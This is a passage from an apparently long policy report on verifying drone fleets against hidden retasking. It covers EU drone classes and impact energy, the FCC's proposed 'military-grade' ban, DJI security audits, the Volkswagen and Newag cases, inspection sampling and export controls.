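Europe now has a standard for such tests. Part 003 of *Aerospace series*, from the European standards body CEN, sets minimum performance for geo-awareness and ways to verify it. The contents list of an earlier draft, CEN's *prEN 4709-003*, includes tests of the alerts, loading and updating zone data, and the warning that geo-awareness isn't working. There are separate tests for makers who choose to add automatic geofencing. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Aerospace series* (2026), became valid on 1 April 2026.

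Passing a geofencing test applies only to the model tested, with the software and map it had that day. A laboratory could have tested a DJI drone in the United States on 12 January 2025 and correctly reported that it refused to enter a no-fly zone. The next day, the owner could have connected the flight app to the internet and pressed "Update", after which the drone would only give a warning. DJI described this as a replacement of its zone data, so a checker who compared only firmware hashes might have missed the change.

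Remote attestation could also cover the map if the drone measured it. Many machines use the same map, unlike a delivery mission, so a checker could keep a reference value for each edition. But temporary restrictions would require frequent new editions, and someone would have to approve them quickly enough for emergencies.

Even then, the checker would learn only that the fence had changed. The law or the contract determines whether the maker was allowed to change it. DJI could turn its European no-fly zones into warnings without breaking the geo-awareness rules, because those rules had never required more than warnings.

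## Can hardware limits put harm out of reach?

Some harms require a machine that is heavy, fast or able to carry a load a long way. If a drone lacks the mass, speed, range, sensors or lifting power to cause such a harm, no software update or new mission can enable it to do so. This is true even if the update comes from the maker, who has the signing key, or the mission comes from the owner.

For example, a drone's battery limits its range. If the battery holds 100 watt-hours and the drone uses 200 watts in flight, it can fly for half an hour and cover 27 kilometres at 15 metres per second. Better software might save a little power, but it can't add energy to the battery. An engineer can estimate the maximum range without reading the drone's code.

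Software changes can overcome some of the limits on a drone's specification sheet. A maker can keep a drone slow by fitting weak motors, or by fitting strong ones and limiting them in firmware. Both drones have the same listed top speed, but a firmware change can make the second one faster. Software that estimates distances from ordinary camera images can also do some of the work of a laser sensor, so leaving out a sensor gives less assurance than limiting lifting power.

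### How hard a drone can hit

The energy of a moving drone depends on its mass and its speed:

kinetic energy = ½ × mass × speed²

With mass in kilograms and speed in metres per second, the answer is in joules. At 19 metres per second, a 249-gram drone has:

½ × 0.249 × 19² ≈ 45 joules

That is about the energy of a one-kilogram bag of sugar that has fallen 4.6 metres. A drone of 55 pounds, or 24.95 kilograms, is just too heavy to count as small under US aviation rules. At the same speed it has:

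½ × 24.95 × 19² ≈ 4,500 joules

The second drone has 100 times the energy because it has 100 times the mass. Speed matters more, since doubling it quadruples the energy.

The European Union sorts drones into classes by mass, speed and, in one case, impact energy. The class helps determine how close to people a pilot may fly. The last column of this table shows the formula's result for each class's limits.

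| Class | Take-off mass | Speed in level flight | Energy at those limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Under 250 g | Up to 19 m/s | 45 J |
| C1 | Under 900 g, or heavier if it passes an impact test | Up to 19 m/s | 162 J at 900 g |
| C2 | Under 4 kg | No limit, but most need a slow mode of 3 m/s | 18 J in slow mode |
| C3 and C4 | Under 25 kg | No limit | No ceiling |
| C5 | Under 25 kg | No limit, but most need a slow mode of 5 m/s | About 310 J in slow mode |
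| C6 | Under 25 kg | Up to 50 m/s | About 31,000 J |

To pass the impact test for C1, a drone must transmit less than 80 joules to a person's head when it hits at terminal velocity, the steady speed a falling object eventually reaches. A 900-gram drone can have twice that much kinetic energy and still pass, because some of the energy goes into bending or breaking the drone. The test uses terminal velocity because a drone that fails in the air may fall faster than it is allowed to fly.

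These classes are sensible protection against accidents, but they do less against deliberate misuse, because the pilot decides when to use the slow mode and the firmware may be all that enforces a speed limit. Limiting energy also doesn't prevent harms such as spying on a neighbour, which a C0 drone with a camera can do.

### Seven kinds of "military-grade" drone

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has proposed a much broader list of worrying capabilities. In December 2025 it put foreign-made drones on its Covered List, which blocks sales authorisation for new models. Models that already had approval could stay on the market (Commercial UAV News, 2026). On 21 July 2026 the FCC proposed ending imports and marketing of the approved models it considers "military-grade".

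A drone or component needs only one of seven features to qualify. In its notice, the FCC (2026) gives a reason for each.

| Feature | The FCC's reason |
|---|---|
| Take-off weight of 55 pounds or more | Larger drones can carry heavy sensors or weapons for longer and further, and could carry out a significant attack on the United States |
| Ability to spray pesticides, defoliants and similar substances | Someone could use them for a chemical or biological attack on people or the food supply |
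| Thermal imaging | It helps forces to operate at night, see through camouflage and choose targets, and makes important sites harder to protect |
| LiDAR, which measures distance with a laser | It can map terrain in three dimensions, reveal structures under foliage and help a drone to navigate without GPS |
| Docking stations, where drones land, recharge and exchange data or cargo | They allow operations around the clock and could launch and service large swarms |
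| Special design to incorporate a "defense article", an item under US arms controls | Such drones allow precision strikes and electronic warfare at lower cost and with less risk to people than crewed aircraft |
| Swarming, including drones built for light shows | Coordinated groups are harder to detect and track, and can overwhelm defences |

The FCC says it based the definition on other agencies' rules and discussed it with national security agencies. According to DroneXL's *FCC Drone Ban Comments Counted* (2026), DJI argues in its filing that no security agency ever endorsed the seven categories, which doesn't necessarily contradict the FCC's account.

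The ban would exempt drones made in the United States, foreign drones that the Pentagon has cleared, drones with enough American content, and anything imported for the federal government or for product testing. Commercial UAV News reports that the exemptions for cleared drones and American content now run to 1 January 2028. Sellers would have 180 days to stop selling the banned drones.

Under the FCC's proposed ban, people who already own a "military-grade" drone could keep flying it. Timm (2026) writes in *The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban* that the rules might "perhaps even ground some features retroactively", but the FCC's notice excludes this from the current proposal. A fleet of 1,000 foreign-made drones bought before the ban would therefore keep every capability that worries the FCC.

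The FCC took comments until 2 September and has not announced a decision. On 1 December, Timm still described the regulations as proposed. Two of the agency's bureaus are handling the matter under delegated authority, so they can adopt the ban without a vote by the commissioners.

### What rescuers, farmers and light-show operators object to

Pilot Institute, a drone-training company, sorted the public comments by position. Of the 3,824 readable ones, 3,770 opposed the ban as written and 16 supported it (DroneXL, 2026). Pilot Institute and DroneXL both filed comments against the proposal. People who fly drones for a living had the most reason to comment, so the count is better evidence of how many kinds of work the definition affects than of what the public thinks.

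The FCC asked whether its seven categories captured military-grade drones. Of the 1,584 filings that addressed this, 1,575 called the definition too broad.

Limits on thermal cameras drew some of the strongest objections, because the same camera can find a hidden soldier or a lost walker by body heat. Kyle Nordfors of Weber County Search and Rescue credits drones with saving 25 to 30 lives and cutting searches from 4.5 hours to under one, according to DroneXL's *Spray Drone Group Seeks FCC Carve-Out as Westborough Votes to Ban Pads*. This is one rescuer's estimate, but the benefit is easy to believe, and 598 filings mentioned search and rescue or firefighting.

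The proposed exemption for federal agencies doesn't extend to sheriffs or local fire departments, which do much of this work. The National Sheriffs' Association asked the FCC to let them keep their existing stock, or to exempt them temporarily if American replacements might not be good enough. A dealer that sells mostly to public safety agencies told the FCC that the American-made Skydio X10 costs two to four times as much as the foreign thermal drone it would replace.

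The LiDAR category is the hardest to defend as written. Some small consumer drones use a short-range laser sensor to avoid trees and walls, and DroneXL points out that this puts DJI's Mini 5 Pro and Neo 2 inside the definition. The Mini 5 Pro weighs about 250 grams, so at 19 metres per second it has roughly 45 joules of kinetic energy. The FCC would give it the same label as a crop sprayer weighing 386 pounds (about 175 kilograms). Reuters, commenting as a news organisation, complained that the LiDAR category has no threshold. A minimum range or mapping accuracy would separate most obstacle sensors from survey instruments, but the category would still include drones used by civilian surveyors.

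The FCC explicitly names light shows. Krishnan (2026), in *Drone Light Show Industry Urges FCC Not to Classify Its Equipment as "Military-Grade"*, reports that an industry coalition met FCC officials in October to argue against that classification. Manufacturers also warned that switching quickly to American equipment could make shows less safe because there are few domestic suppliers. The FCC says it is worried about drones that coordinate autonomously, while light-show drones usually follow paths that a designer planned in advance. But one computer can redirect an entire light-show fleet at once, so the FCC's concern has some basis.

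Spray drones pose a similar problem. The equipment that spreads pesticide evenly over a field could also spread something more harmful, and nobody can build a useful sprayer that lacks this ability. The trade journalist McNabb notes that many American farm operators rely on foreign aircraft. A spray-drone group has asked the FCC to exempt sprayers already covered by the aviation rules for agricultural aircraft.

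In 990 filings, many critics asked the FCC to define "military-grade" by weapons, electronic warfare or hostile autonomy instead of ordinary hardware. That definition would spare rescuers and farmers, but it would do much less to prevent retasking, because a drone intended for retasking may look civilian when it is sold.

### The case for the proposal

The fullest defence comes from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank. It mainly argues that regulators should judge a drone by what it can do, whatever the maker calls it. This is a good principle for anyone worried about retasking, since a civilian label does not limit later use.

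Ukrainian units have extensively used DJI's Mavic 3 Enterprise and its thermal version for reconnaissance and for directing long-range fire, even though DJI sells these drones for civilian work. Both weigh far less than 55 pounds, so a 55-pound limit alone would not cover them.

The think tank's argument about weight is less convincing. The think tank compares commercial drones above the FCC's 55-pound threshold with two military models, Iran's smallest Shahed (about 298 pounds) and Ukraine's Liutyi (more than 600 pounds). Those weights would better support a much higher threshold, although DJI's largest sprayer, the Agras T100, would exceed that too.

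The Foundation for Defense of Democracies wants the FCC to go further and add a category for jam-resistant radio links, control beyond the pilot's sight, and systems that let one person command many aircraft. Soldiers value these features, and any large delivery company would too. The 1,000 grocery drones need reliable links and a few staff who can supervise many flights, so a new foreign-made fleet like this would almost automatically count as "military-grade".

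Other supporters included American makers of farm drones and thermal sensors, and investors in the industry. They argued that Chinese companies sell below cost and that Chinese control of the software in spray drones puts the food supply at risk. Many would gain from the ban, though this doesn't make them wrong. Pilot Institute also counts Skydio among the 16 supporters, but Skydio asked for careful calibration and reasonable time to adjust.

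The proposal limits drones by origin as well as capability, so an American drone with the same weight and sensors could stay on sale. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies defends this distinction by citing the SiFly Q250, an American drone in the heavy class, and arguing that its domestic hardware and software set it apart from products that may retain links to adversaries. The distinction makes sense if the main worry is a foreign maker acting under government orders, but not if it is an owner or an intruder.

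### The toy-drone exemption

A month earlier, the FCC had provided an example of a much tighter limit. The Pentagon determined on 12 June 2026 that foreign-made toy drones posed no unacceptable risk, and the FCC took them off the Covered List three days later. DroneLife (2026) called the announcement one of the clearest public explanations yet of which capabilities officials associate with higher risk.

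CAICT's *United States*, a summary from a Chinese research institute, lists the conditions. A toy drone may:

- weigh no more than 150 grams at take-off
- fly no more than 100 metres away, within sight
- fly no higher than 300 feet (about 91 metres)
- fly no faster than 10 metres per second
- stay in the air for no more than 10 minutes
- have no satellite positioning or equivalent system, and no network connection

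At its maximum weight and speed, such a drone has 7.5 joules of kinetic energy, a sixth as much as the 249-gram drone. The last condition may matter more for quiet retasking, because without a network connection the maker can't send an over-the-air update, and without positioning nobody can give the drone a list of places to visit. The Pentagon's explanation, quoted in In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Removes “Toy Drones” From Its Covered List*, was that toys lack the relevant features in "range, endurance, sensing, payload, connectivity, and data collection and storage".

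The exemption also excludes drones with cameras. The Next Web's *The FCC reopens the door to Chinese toy drones* reports that even DJI's Neo, which weighs less than 150 grams, may not qualify because it has one. Very little useful equipment could qualify, since a drone within these limits can serve as a toy but can't deliver a prescription, inspect a roof or find a missing person.

### Why useful machines keep some capacity for harm

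The toy rules remove most of the capacity for harm, but also nearly all of the useful work. Limits loose enough to allow that work, such as the "military-grade" definition, also allow a good deal of harm. The grocery drones have to lift a bag of shopping, carry it several kilometres, find an address and come down near a house. Taking away any of those abilities would make the fleet safer but end the deliveries.

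Some hardware limits would barely interfere with a fleet's civilian work. A company that delivers only prescriptions doesn't need a drone that can lift 20 kilograms, and a pavement robot that never carries passengers doesn't need the motors of a car. A regulator could reasonably ask operators to buy the smallest machine that can do the job. Companies would resist, because a larger machine can take on new work later. That flexibility is commercially valuable, but it also makes retasking possible.

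Limiting each machine doesn't limit the fleet's total capacity. One hundred 249-gram drones flying at 19 metres per second have a combined kinetic energy of about 4,500 joules, as much as the single 55-pound drone, though a hundred light impacts in different places would be less dangerous than one heavy one. Payload and surveillance capacity add up more directly. If each of the 1,000 delivery drones can carry 2 kilograms, the fleet can lift 2 tonnes at once. A thousand small cameras can watch far more of a city than one excellent camera.

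The FCC's swarming category addresses this problem, but hardware limits restrict swarming less than any other category. Drones coordinate through software, using radios and computers that many already carry, so a maker might sell an ordinary drone and add coordination in a later update. The definition covers systems "specially designed" to manage swarms and drones "purpose-built" for formation flight, so it depends on what the maker intended at the time of design. A licence can limit the number of drones more directly, as the proposed US permit for package delivery would, but somebody has to enforce it.

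### Weighing and measuring a sample

Outsiders can check physical limits more easily than almost anything else about a drone. A laboratory can buy several drones, weigh them, time them over a measured course, fly them until their batteries run out and find the heaviest load they can lift. It can also open one to see which sensors and radios it carries. It doesn't need source code, a signing key or the maker's cooperation. A foreign government could repeat the measurements on its own sample and expect similar results.

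Some tests prove more than others. Weighing a drone gives the same result whatever firmware it runs, but a speed test shows only how fast the current firmware lets it fly. The laboratory would also have to estimate how fast the drone could fly without that restriction, given its motors, propellers and battery. The same applies to tests of height and flight time.

Secretly altering a few machines is harder in hardware than in software, because the maker needs different parts and a way to send the altered machines to the intended customer. A maker could still do it, and a random sample might miss those machines, but weighing is quick enough to check every one. At 30 seconds each, all 1,000 drones would take a little over eight hours. Weighing would miss changes that add no noticeable weight, such as an extra radio chip.

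Most of the FCC's categories would be fairly easy to check this way. Anyone can weigh a drone or see a spray tank, and an engineer can recognise a thermal camera or a LiDAR sensor. Laboratory tests can't show whether a maker "specially designed" a drone for a military part, though design documents might help.

Parts added later are harder to deal with. The laboratory's results cover only the drones it received, and the owner keeps the others in its own depots for years. A delivery drone needs spare lifting power to carry parcels, and it can use that power to carry any object of suitable size and weight. Weighing the fleet again would reveal some additions, but a drone's take-off weight changes with every parcel, so a reading within the normal range wouldn't show what the drone was carrying. Import rules leave the same gap, because the FCC's proposal covers some foreign components as well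 as complete drones, but not American-made parts or equipment that people already own. The measured lifting limit still helps a checker estimate how heavy an added part could be.

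## What can an independent laboratory establish by testing the machines?

A laboratory can establish how the machines it received behaved, with their installed software, under the conditions it tested. It can prove that a dangerous function exists by finding it once, as Ruter did when it traced Yutong's connection to a bus's power supply. Proving that no such function exists is much harder, because a hidden one may respond only to a condition that nobody tested.

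### OnDefend's test of two DJI drones

The US government was supposed to carry out a security review of DJI in 2025 but had not started it by the December deadline, according to Digital Camera World's *The US never conducted its promised security review of DJI*. By then DJI had commissioned its own review from OnDefend, a US cybersecurity company, which published the results as *DJI Security Assessment* (2026).

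Between 21 October 2025 and 13 March 2026, OnDefend tested two units each of DJI's Air 3S, a consumer camera drone, and Matrice 4E, a drone for businesses, along with their controllers and apps. It bought the consumer drones without telling DJI and took the business ones from a dealer's existing stock. This was a sensible precaution, because a maker that knows which drones a laboratory will test can prepare them specially.

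The testers recorded the controllers' internet traffic before, during and after flights. They reverse-engineered the apps, tried to break into the controllers and tried to install altered firmware. They scanned for radio signals between 1 MHz and 6 GHz and traced each one to a component. Finally, they dismantled the drones and compared the parts with the expected list.

OnDefend reported ten low-risk findings and none of higher risk. It also listed 13 "observations", its term for behaviour that doesn't amount to a vulnerability. It found "no viable pathways for hijacking or weaponization" and no clear evidence of a back door (a hidden way to get into or control a system). It saw no data leave the United States. DJI's Local Data Mode, which is meant to keep the flight app offline, stopped the app from sending user data, but other software on the controller could still connect.

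One of OnDefend's recommendations to DJI was to remove the antenna parts for an optional 4G mobile connection from drones sold in the United States. An antenna can't transmit by itself, but leaving it in place makes it easier for somebody to add a connection later that could be used to retask the drone.

The published methodology describes a detailed study of the apps but no comparable study of the firmware that flies the drone. It requires a record of every firmware version tested, but the published report doesn't list the versions. DJI acknowledged that the findings apply only to the versions OnDefend evaluated, so an owner can't tell whether they apply to a particular drone.

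### A flaw that the test did not report

In August 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in 16 DJI models, including the Air 3S, that could give an attacker access to flight commands. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists it as *CVE-2026-78306*. *CVE-2026-78251* (2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates a second flaw in the same models "critical", though on a different scale from OnDefend's.

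Both entries cover Air 3S firmware up to version 01.00.1400. In late November 2025, about a month into OnDefend's test, J. Dub asked about that version on a drone owners' forum, in *air 3s firmware 01.00.1400 fixed known issues?*. OnDefend therefore probably had affected drones in its laboratory, but nothing in its published list clearly matches the first flaw.

This shows that capable testers with five months and the actual drones can miss, or leave out, something that matters for hijacking. It isn't evidence of a back door, since programmers often make this kind of mistake, and it doesn't show that OnDefend was careless.

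### Earlier audits of DJI

DJI had published several earlier audits. A penetration tester, someone companies pay to try to break into their systems, reviewed them in sUAS News' *Inside the DJI Trust Center* (2026). Most examined where the drones sent their data, but a drone that never sends a photograph abroad might still be retasked by harmful firmware from its maker.

Kivu, a US security firm, tested four consumer drones in 2018. It bought them independently, and DJI gave it access to engineers and to the source code of one app. Kivu concluded that users could control what data the drones collected, stored and transmitted. DJI's lawyers had commissioned the study, which could have let the company keep an unfavourable result private.

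In 2019, the US Interior Department approved a Government Edition of two DJI drone models for non-sensitive work only. This version had no Wi-Fi or over-the-air updates, and nobody could update it without a new round of checks. Idaho National Laboratory tested for data leaks that year and found none, but added, "that does not mean it cannot happen".

In 2020 the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton found that a DJI Government Edition drone, which was supposed to run only approved software, could reach DJI's ordinary servers and download firmware meant for the standard version. DJI supplied updates during the test, and Booz Allen then stopped counting the problem as a vulnerability. Another consultancy, FTI, reviewed the drones' data transmissions in 2020 and 2024. It reported that transmissions to DJI's own infrastructure stayed in the United States, while some traffic to other companies went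 to Germany and Ireland.

sUAS News complains that makers fix the worst findings before the public sees a summary. Customers naturally want flaws fixed quickly, so the repairs are not the problem. But the first result is useful too, because it gives outsiders some idea of what an untested version might contain.

sUAS News goes too far when it argues that OnDefend's results contradict DJI's old promise that the Government Edition could never share data. OnDefend tested ordinary drones, and it found that the flight app's user data stayed put. sUAS News has a stronger case when it objects that DJI presents narrow tests as general guarantees. Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, said the findings confirmed that "our products are secure". *Restricting Chinese Drones, The U.S. Is Only Asking for Trouble*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, went further and cited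 the test as proof that the alleged risks are "groundless". A test of four drones isn't enough to support either statement.

The review by sUAS News also says plainly that none of the documents shows DJI sending data secretly or hiding a back door.

### What Blue UAS and Green UAS check

The United States also has standing programmes for vetting drones. One of them, Blue UAS, is the Pentagon's list of unmanned aircraft systems (UAS) that its units may buy and fly. DroneXL reports that the main list grew from five models in 2020 to more than 50 by early 2026.

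The Blue UAS programme provides an outside check of where a drone's parts come from, followed by a cybersecurity assessment. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual US defence law, restricts components from China and some other countries, but Congress did not create an agency to certify compliance. A maker that advertises a drone as "NDAA-compliant" may therefore be making a claim that no one else has checked.

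According to DCMA, the Pentagon agency that now runs the Blue UAS list, a maker that wants to join must submit a checklist and hire a "Recognized Assessor", which examines the maker and the drone and files a report. Defense Daily's *Drone Assessors Selected To Help DIU Speed Inclusion On Blue UAS List* names six such assessors. Makers pay for their own tests, DroneLife notes, so anyone who distrusts OnDefend's work because DJI commissioned it has reason for some of the same doubts here. However, the Pentagon sets the requirements for these assessments, whereas DJI authorised the rules for OnDefend's test.

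AUVSI, a trade association that represents the drone and robotics industry, also examines the industry's drones through a similar programme called Green UAS. Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUVSI Enhances Green UAS Program With New Tiers* describes two levels. "Cleared" covers the origin of components, foreign ownership and control, and basic cybersecurity. "Certified" examines cybersecurity more deeply and also looks at how people operate the drone remotely. Green UAS certification has also satisfied the Blue UAS requirements, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *AUVSI Announced as a Blue UAS Recognized Assessor*.

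India's army has its own laboratory that checks military drones for swapped Chinese components, secret commands and software that could allow remote interference, according to *Indian drone lab searches military aircraft for swapped components* (Udinmwen, 2026).

These programmes give a buyer some assurance against misuse by a foreign supplier or an intruder, but they give the public much less assurance against misuse by the buyer. The Blue UAS list, for example, identifies drones that are acceptable for military use, so being able to do military work is hardly a reason to keep a drone off it.

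### Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in the laboratory

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. Official tests put a car on rollers and run it through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's engine software recognised these tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million diesel cars worldwide had the software.

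The official laboratories measured emissions correctly, but Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted less in the laboratory than on the road. Engineers at West Virginia University discovered this by fitting portable equipment to a few cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They weren't looking for fraud and didn't need the source code. California's regulator repeated the measurements and pressed Volkswagen for an explanation until the company admitted cheating.

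A drone has a clock, a satellite receiver and motion sensors, so its software has at least as much information about its surroundings as Volkswagen's cars had. A laboratory can reduce the problem by flying drones on real routes for long periods, and by testing drones that have already been in service for months. OnDefend flew outdoors as well as indoors, which helps. Road tests were better placed to catch Volkswagen, because its cars polluted on nearly every journey. A harmful function in a drone might operate once, on a date that nobody outside the company knows.

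### The Newag trains

In 2022 several Impuls trains from the Polish maker Newag would not start after maintenance at SPS, an independent workshop. SPS hired three engineers from Dragon Sector, a Polish group of security specialists, to find out why. They examined the software in the trains' computers and reported hidden conditions for locking the trains. Some of these seemed designed to catch trains that had visited a competitor's workshop. According to RAILTARGET, another was supposed to stop a train after a million kilometres, and other railway companies came forward with similar experiences.

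Newag denies the findings and has questioned whether the code existed. Poland's national computer emergency team considered the engineers' conclusions credible. The engineers also got the trains running again, which supports their explanation of the fault but doesn't show who wrote the code or why.

These trains would probably have passed an ordinary acceptance test, because they ran normally until a certain condition was met. The engineers had access to the software and a strong reason to look, because trains had stopped working. OnDefend had no such clue with the DJI drones, and nobody will have a broken machine to investigate if a fleet's hidden function has never operated.

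Newag responded with two lawsuits against SPS and the engineers. It wants $1.7 million in one for copyright violations and unfair competition, and $1.36 million in the other for unfair competition and damage to its reputation, according to Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts*. The Warsaw District Court held the first hearing in one of the cases on 28 August 2024. Krechetov and Savenkova report in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* that SPS was preparing a counterclaim and that Poland's competition authority and prosecutors had taken up the matter. No court is publicly known to have decided whether Newag put locks in the software or whether the engineers broke the law by examining it.

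The second question matters to anyone outside the manufacturer who wants to study closed firmware. The engineers had to decompile the software, turning the finished program back into something people can read. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that a lawful purchaser may do this without the maker's permission to correct errors. Newag (2025) argues that the railway never bought a licence for the control software, so the railway, SPS and the engineers all lacked that right. Newag also says the engineers corrected nothing. If the courts agree with Newag, a city that buys a drone fleet may need a contract that explicitly allows its laboratory to examine the firmware.

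### How many drones to inspect

Suppose that somebody has altered ten of the 1,000 delivery drones, and a laboratory inspects 258 chosen at random. That leaves 742 uninspected. The first altered drone has a 742 in 1,000 chance of being among them. If it is, 741 uninspected places remain among the other 999 drones, so the second has a 741 in 999 chance, and so on. The laboratory misses all ten with a probability of:

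742/1,000 × 741/999 × … × 733/991 ≈ 0.0498

It therefore has just over a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. With 257 inspections, the chance falls slightly below 95 per cent. If only one drone is altered, the laboratory's chance of finding it equals the share of the fleet it inspects, so it needs to inspect 950 for a 95 per cent chance.

| Altered drones in a fleet of 1,000 | Inspections for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one |
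|---|---|
| 100 | 29 |
| 10 | 258 |
| 1 | 950 |

The proportion of altered drones usually matters more than the size of the fleet. If one drone in a hundred were altered, the laboratory would need 258 inspections for a fleet of 1,000 and 298 for a fleet of 100,000. Inspecting two units of a model reveals little about rare tampering. If one Air 3S in a hundred had an altered part, two units chosen at random would both be normal 98 per cent of the time. OnDefend's comparison of parts was useful evidence about the usual design, but not about whether a few customers received something different.

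These figures depend on two assumptions that can easily fail. The laboratory must choose the drones itself, because an owner who knows which ten are altered can keep them out of the sample. It must also recognise the alteration in any altered drone it inspects. If it has only a 60 per cent chance of recognising this particular alteration, its overall chance of finding it falls from 95 per cent to 57 per cent. Inspecting more drones with the same method would barely help, since all ten probably have the same alteration.

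OnDefend spent nearly five months on four drones, and a thorough inspection may leave a drone unfit to fly. Samples of 258 or 950 drones are therefore practical only for quick checks, such as comparing firmware hashes or weighing the drones. A laboratory would more realistically study a few drones in depth and then use quick checks to see whether the others match.

### Why a clean sample does not cover the next update

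Suppose the laboratory goes further and inspects all 1,000 drones on Monday, and every one is clean. That night the maker signs a new release and the fleet installs it. The laboratory's results are still correct for the old firmware, but no drone is running it anymore. The new release may contain a function that the old one didn't, which Monday's inspections could not have revealed.

A clean result gives some indication of how the maker has behaved so far. That may be a reasonable basis for trusting an honest company's next release, but not if the worry is that a government will give the company an order next year.

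For example, DJI released firmware version 01.00.1600 for the Air 3S on 11 May 2026, according to the drone dealer Coptrz. OnDefend had finished testing two months earlier, and its report is dated 14 May. When DJI published the results on 28 May, owners who kept their drones up to date were already running software released after the test. DJI's notes described the update as fixing known issues and improving stability, so a checker could learn almost nothing from them about what changed.

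### Whether finding no back door is evidence that none exists

sUAS News accuses DJI's audits of presenting an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. The objection is fair if the testers would have been unlikely to find a back door anyway. But a search that would probably have found one is evidence when it finds nothing, in the same way that an empty result from a good medical scan is reassuring.

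Suppose ten of 100 drone models have a back door, and two laboratories each test all 100 without raising a false alarm. The first laboratory finds seven of the ten, so 93 models pass and three of those still have a back door. The risk for a model that passes has fallen from 10 per cent to about 3. The second laboratory finds only one of the ten, so nine remain among the 99 that pass, and the risk is still about 9 per cent. Both laboratories would report "no back door found" for a model that passes.

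The quality of a search therefore matters more than its result, and it varies with the kind of back door. OnDefend would have had a good chance of noticing a drone that regularly sent data to an unexplained server or transmitted on an undocumented frequency. It had a much smaller chance of noticing dormant code in the flight firmware, which produces no traffic or radio signals until it runs. A deliberate weakness may also look exactly like an honest mistake, and the August disclosures show that there were serious mistakes a test could miss. Software testers sometimes plant known faults to measure how many a team finds. OnDefend published no such figure, so readers have to guess how much its search would have caught.

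DJI can reasonably reply that no company could prove its product contains nothing hidden. It points out that the US government restricted its drones without identifying a specific vulnerability, and it has appealed. Its critics can answer that a regulator must sometimes act on a risk before anyone can demonstrate it. Laboratory results can't settle this disagreement, because it is about who should bear the burden of proof.

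The dispute may matter less for quiet retasking than it seems, because the maker could add a harmful function in a later signed update even after a perfect search found nothing.

### What source code and repeated tests would add

Source code would help most with functions that stay dormant during tests, because a reviewer can see a condition that checks a date or a place without having to recreate it. *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones* (2026) notes that some research on defending drones depends on open autopilot software and has no equivalent for closed consumer models. Makers can narrow that gap by showing their code to a laboratory in confidence, as DJI did with one app for Kivu. The laboratory would also need a reproducible build to confirm that the drones' firmware was compiled from the code it reviewed.

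A reviewer who knows what to look for can find hidden functions by examining only the finished firmware. After the Volkswagen scandal, researchers in Germany and California built a tool to search car engine software for code that recognised emissions tests. They ran it on about 900 firmware versions spanning eight years and found likely cheating code in more than 400. The researchers already knew how the official test worked and what the software had to detect, so searching for unfamiliar kinds of hidden function would be harder.

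Laboratories can deal with updates by repeating their tests. OnDefend recommends a full test of every hardware and firmware version, with "statistically significant sample sizes", and regular smaller tests in between. OnDefend presumably has a commercial interest in such testing, but its advice follows from the limits of its own results. Later tests should also cost less than the first, because a laboratory that has studied one version can focus on what changed in the next.

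How much protection a test gives depends on its timing. If the drones install an update on the day of its release and the laboratory reports a month later, the test can at best detect a harmful function that has already been on the fleet for a month. The Interior Department's rule for its Government Edition drones gave stronger protection because it kept new software off the drones until somebody had checked it. However, such a rule also delays security fixes. Both flaws disclosed in August 2026 require a firmware update, and a fleet that held it back for a five-month test would have flown with known weaknesses during that time.

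## Can export controls verify where machines go and what they are used for?

Export controls can keep some machines from a suspicious buyer, but they seldom verify where a machine ends up and reveal almost nothing about the software it later runs. For most sales, the exporting government relies on what the seller and buyer declare. It can also order an end-use check, in which an official confirms where a controlled item is and how the buyer uses it, but only a tiny share of exports get one.

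### From sale to inspection

Suppose the delivery company sells 50 of its 1,000 drones to a courier firm abroad. A foreign company made the drones, but US export rules still apply because they cover nearly everything that leaves the country. The sale could go through five steps:

1. **Classification.** The seller compares the drone's technical features with the Commerce Control List, the US list of dual-use items, which are those suited to both civilian and military purposes.
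2. **Licence.** The drone's classification, the destination, the buyer and the intended use determine whether the seller needs permission.
3. **End-user statement.** The buyer signs a declaration of who will use the drones, where and for what, and usually promises not to pass them on without approval.
4. **Shipment.** The seller files an export record, and customs officers can hold the goods.
5. **End-use check.** An official may visit the buyer, either before the government grants the licence or after the drones arrive.

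Many sales involve only the first and fourth steps. Unlisted goods are labelled EAR99 and need no licence in most situations, according to official guidance reproduced by the shipping insurer Steamship Mutual. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Know your customer guidance*, an exporter who sees no "red flags" has no general duty to investigate what the customer says. A false statement may help a prosecutor later, but it looks the same as a true one at the time of export.

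Licensing involves more scrutiny, though still mostly of documents. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* records about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, with an average processing time of 62 days. In fiscal year 2025, which ended in September, the bureau completed 54 pre-shipment checks on buyers, roughly one for every 560 applications.

### Which drones and robots need a licence

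Two international arrangements supply most of the thresholds. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. The German federal government (Bundesregierung, 2026) describes it as politically binding and lists 42 members, including Russia but not China. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has 35 members, also not including China. Neither arrangement has inspectors. Members write the agreed lists into their own laws and decide individual sales themselves.

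| List | Drones it covers | Civilian examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar dual-use list | Those that can fly beyond the operator's natural sight and either stay up for at least an hour, or stay up for at least 30 minutes and fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 km/h | Long-endurance survey drones and some delivery drones |
| MTCR Category I | Range of at least 300 km and payload of at least 500 kg | A few large cargo drones |
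| MTCR Category II | Range of at least 300 km with any payload, or a spraying system of more than 20 litres on a drone that can fly itself or go beyond sight | Some fixed-wing drones and many crop sprayers |

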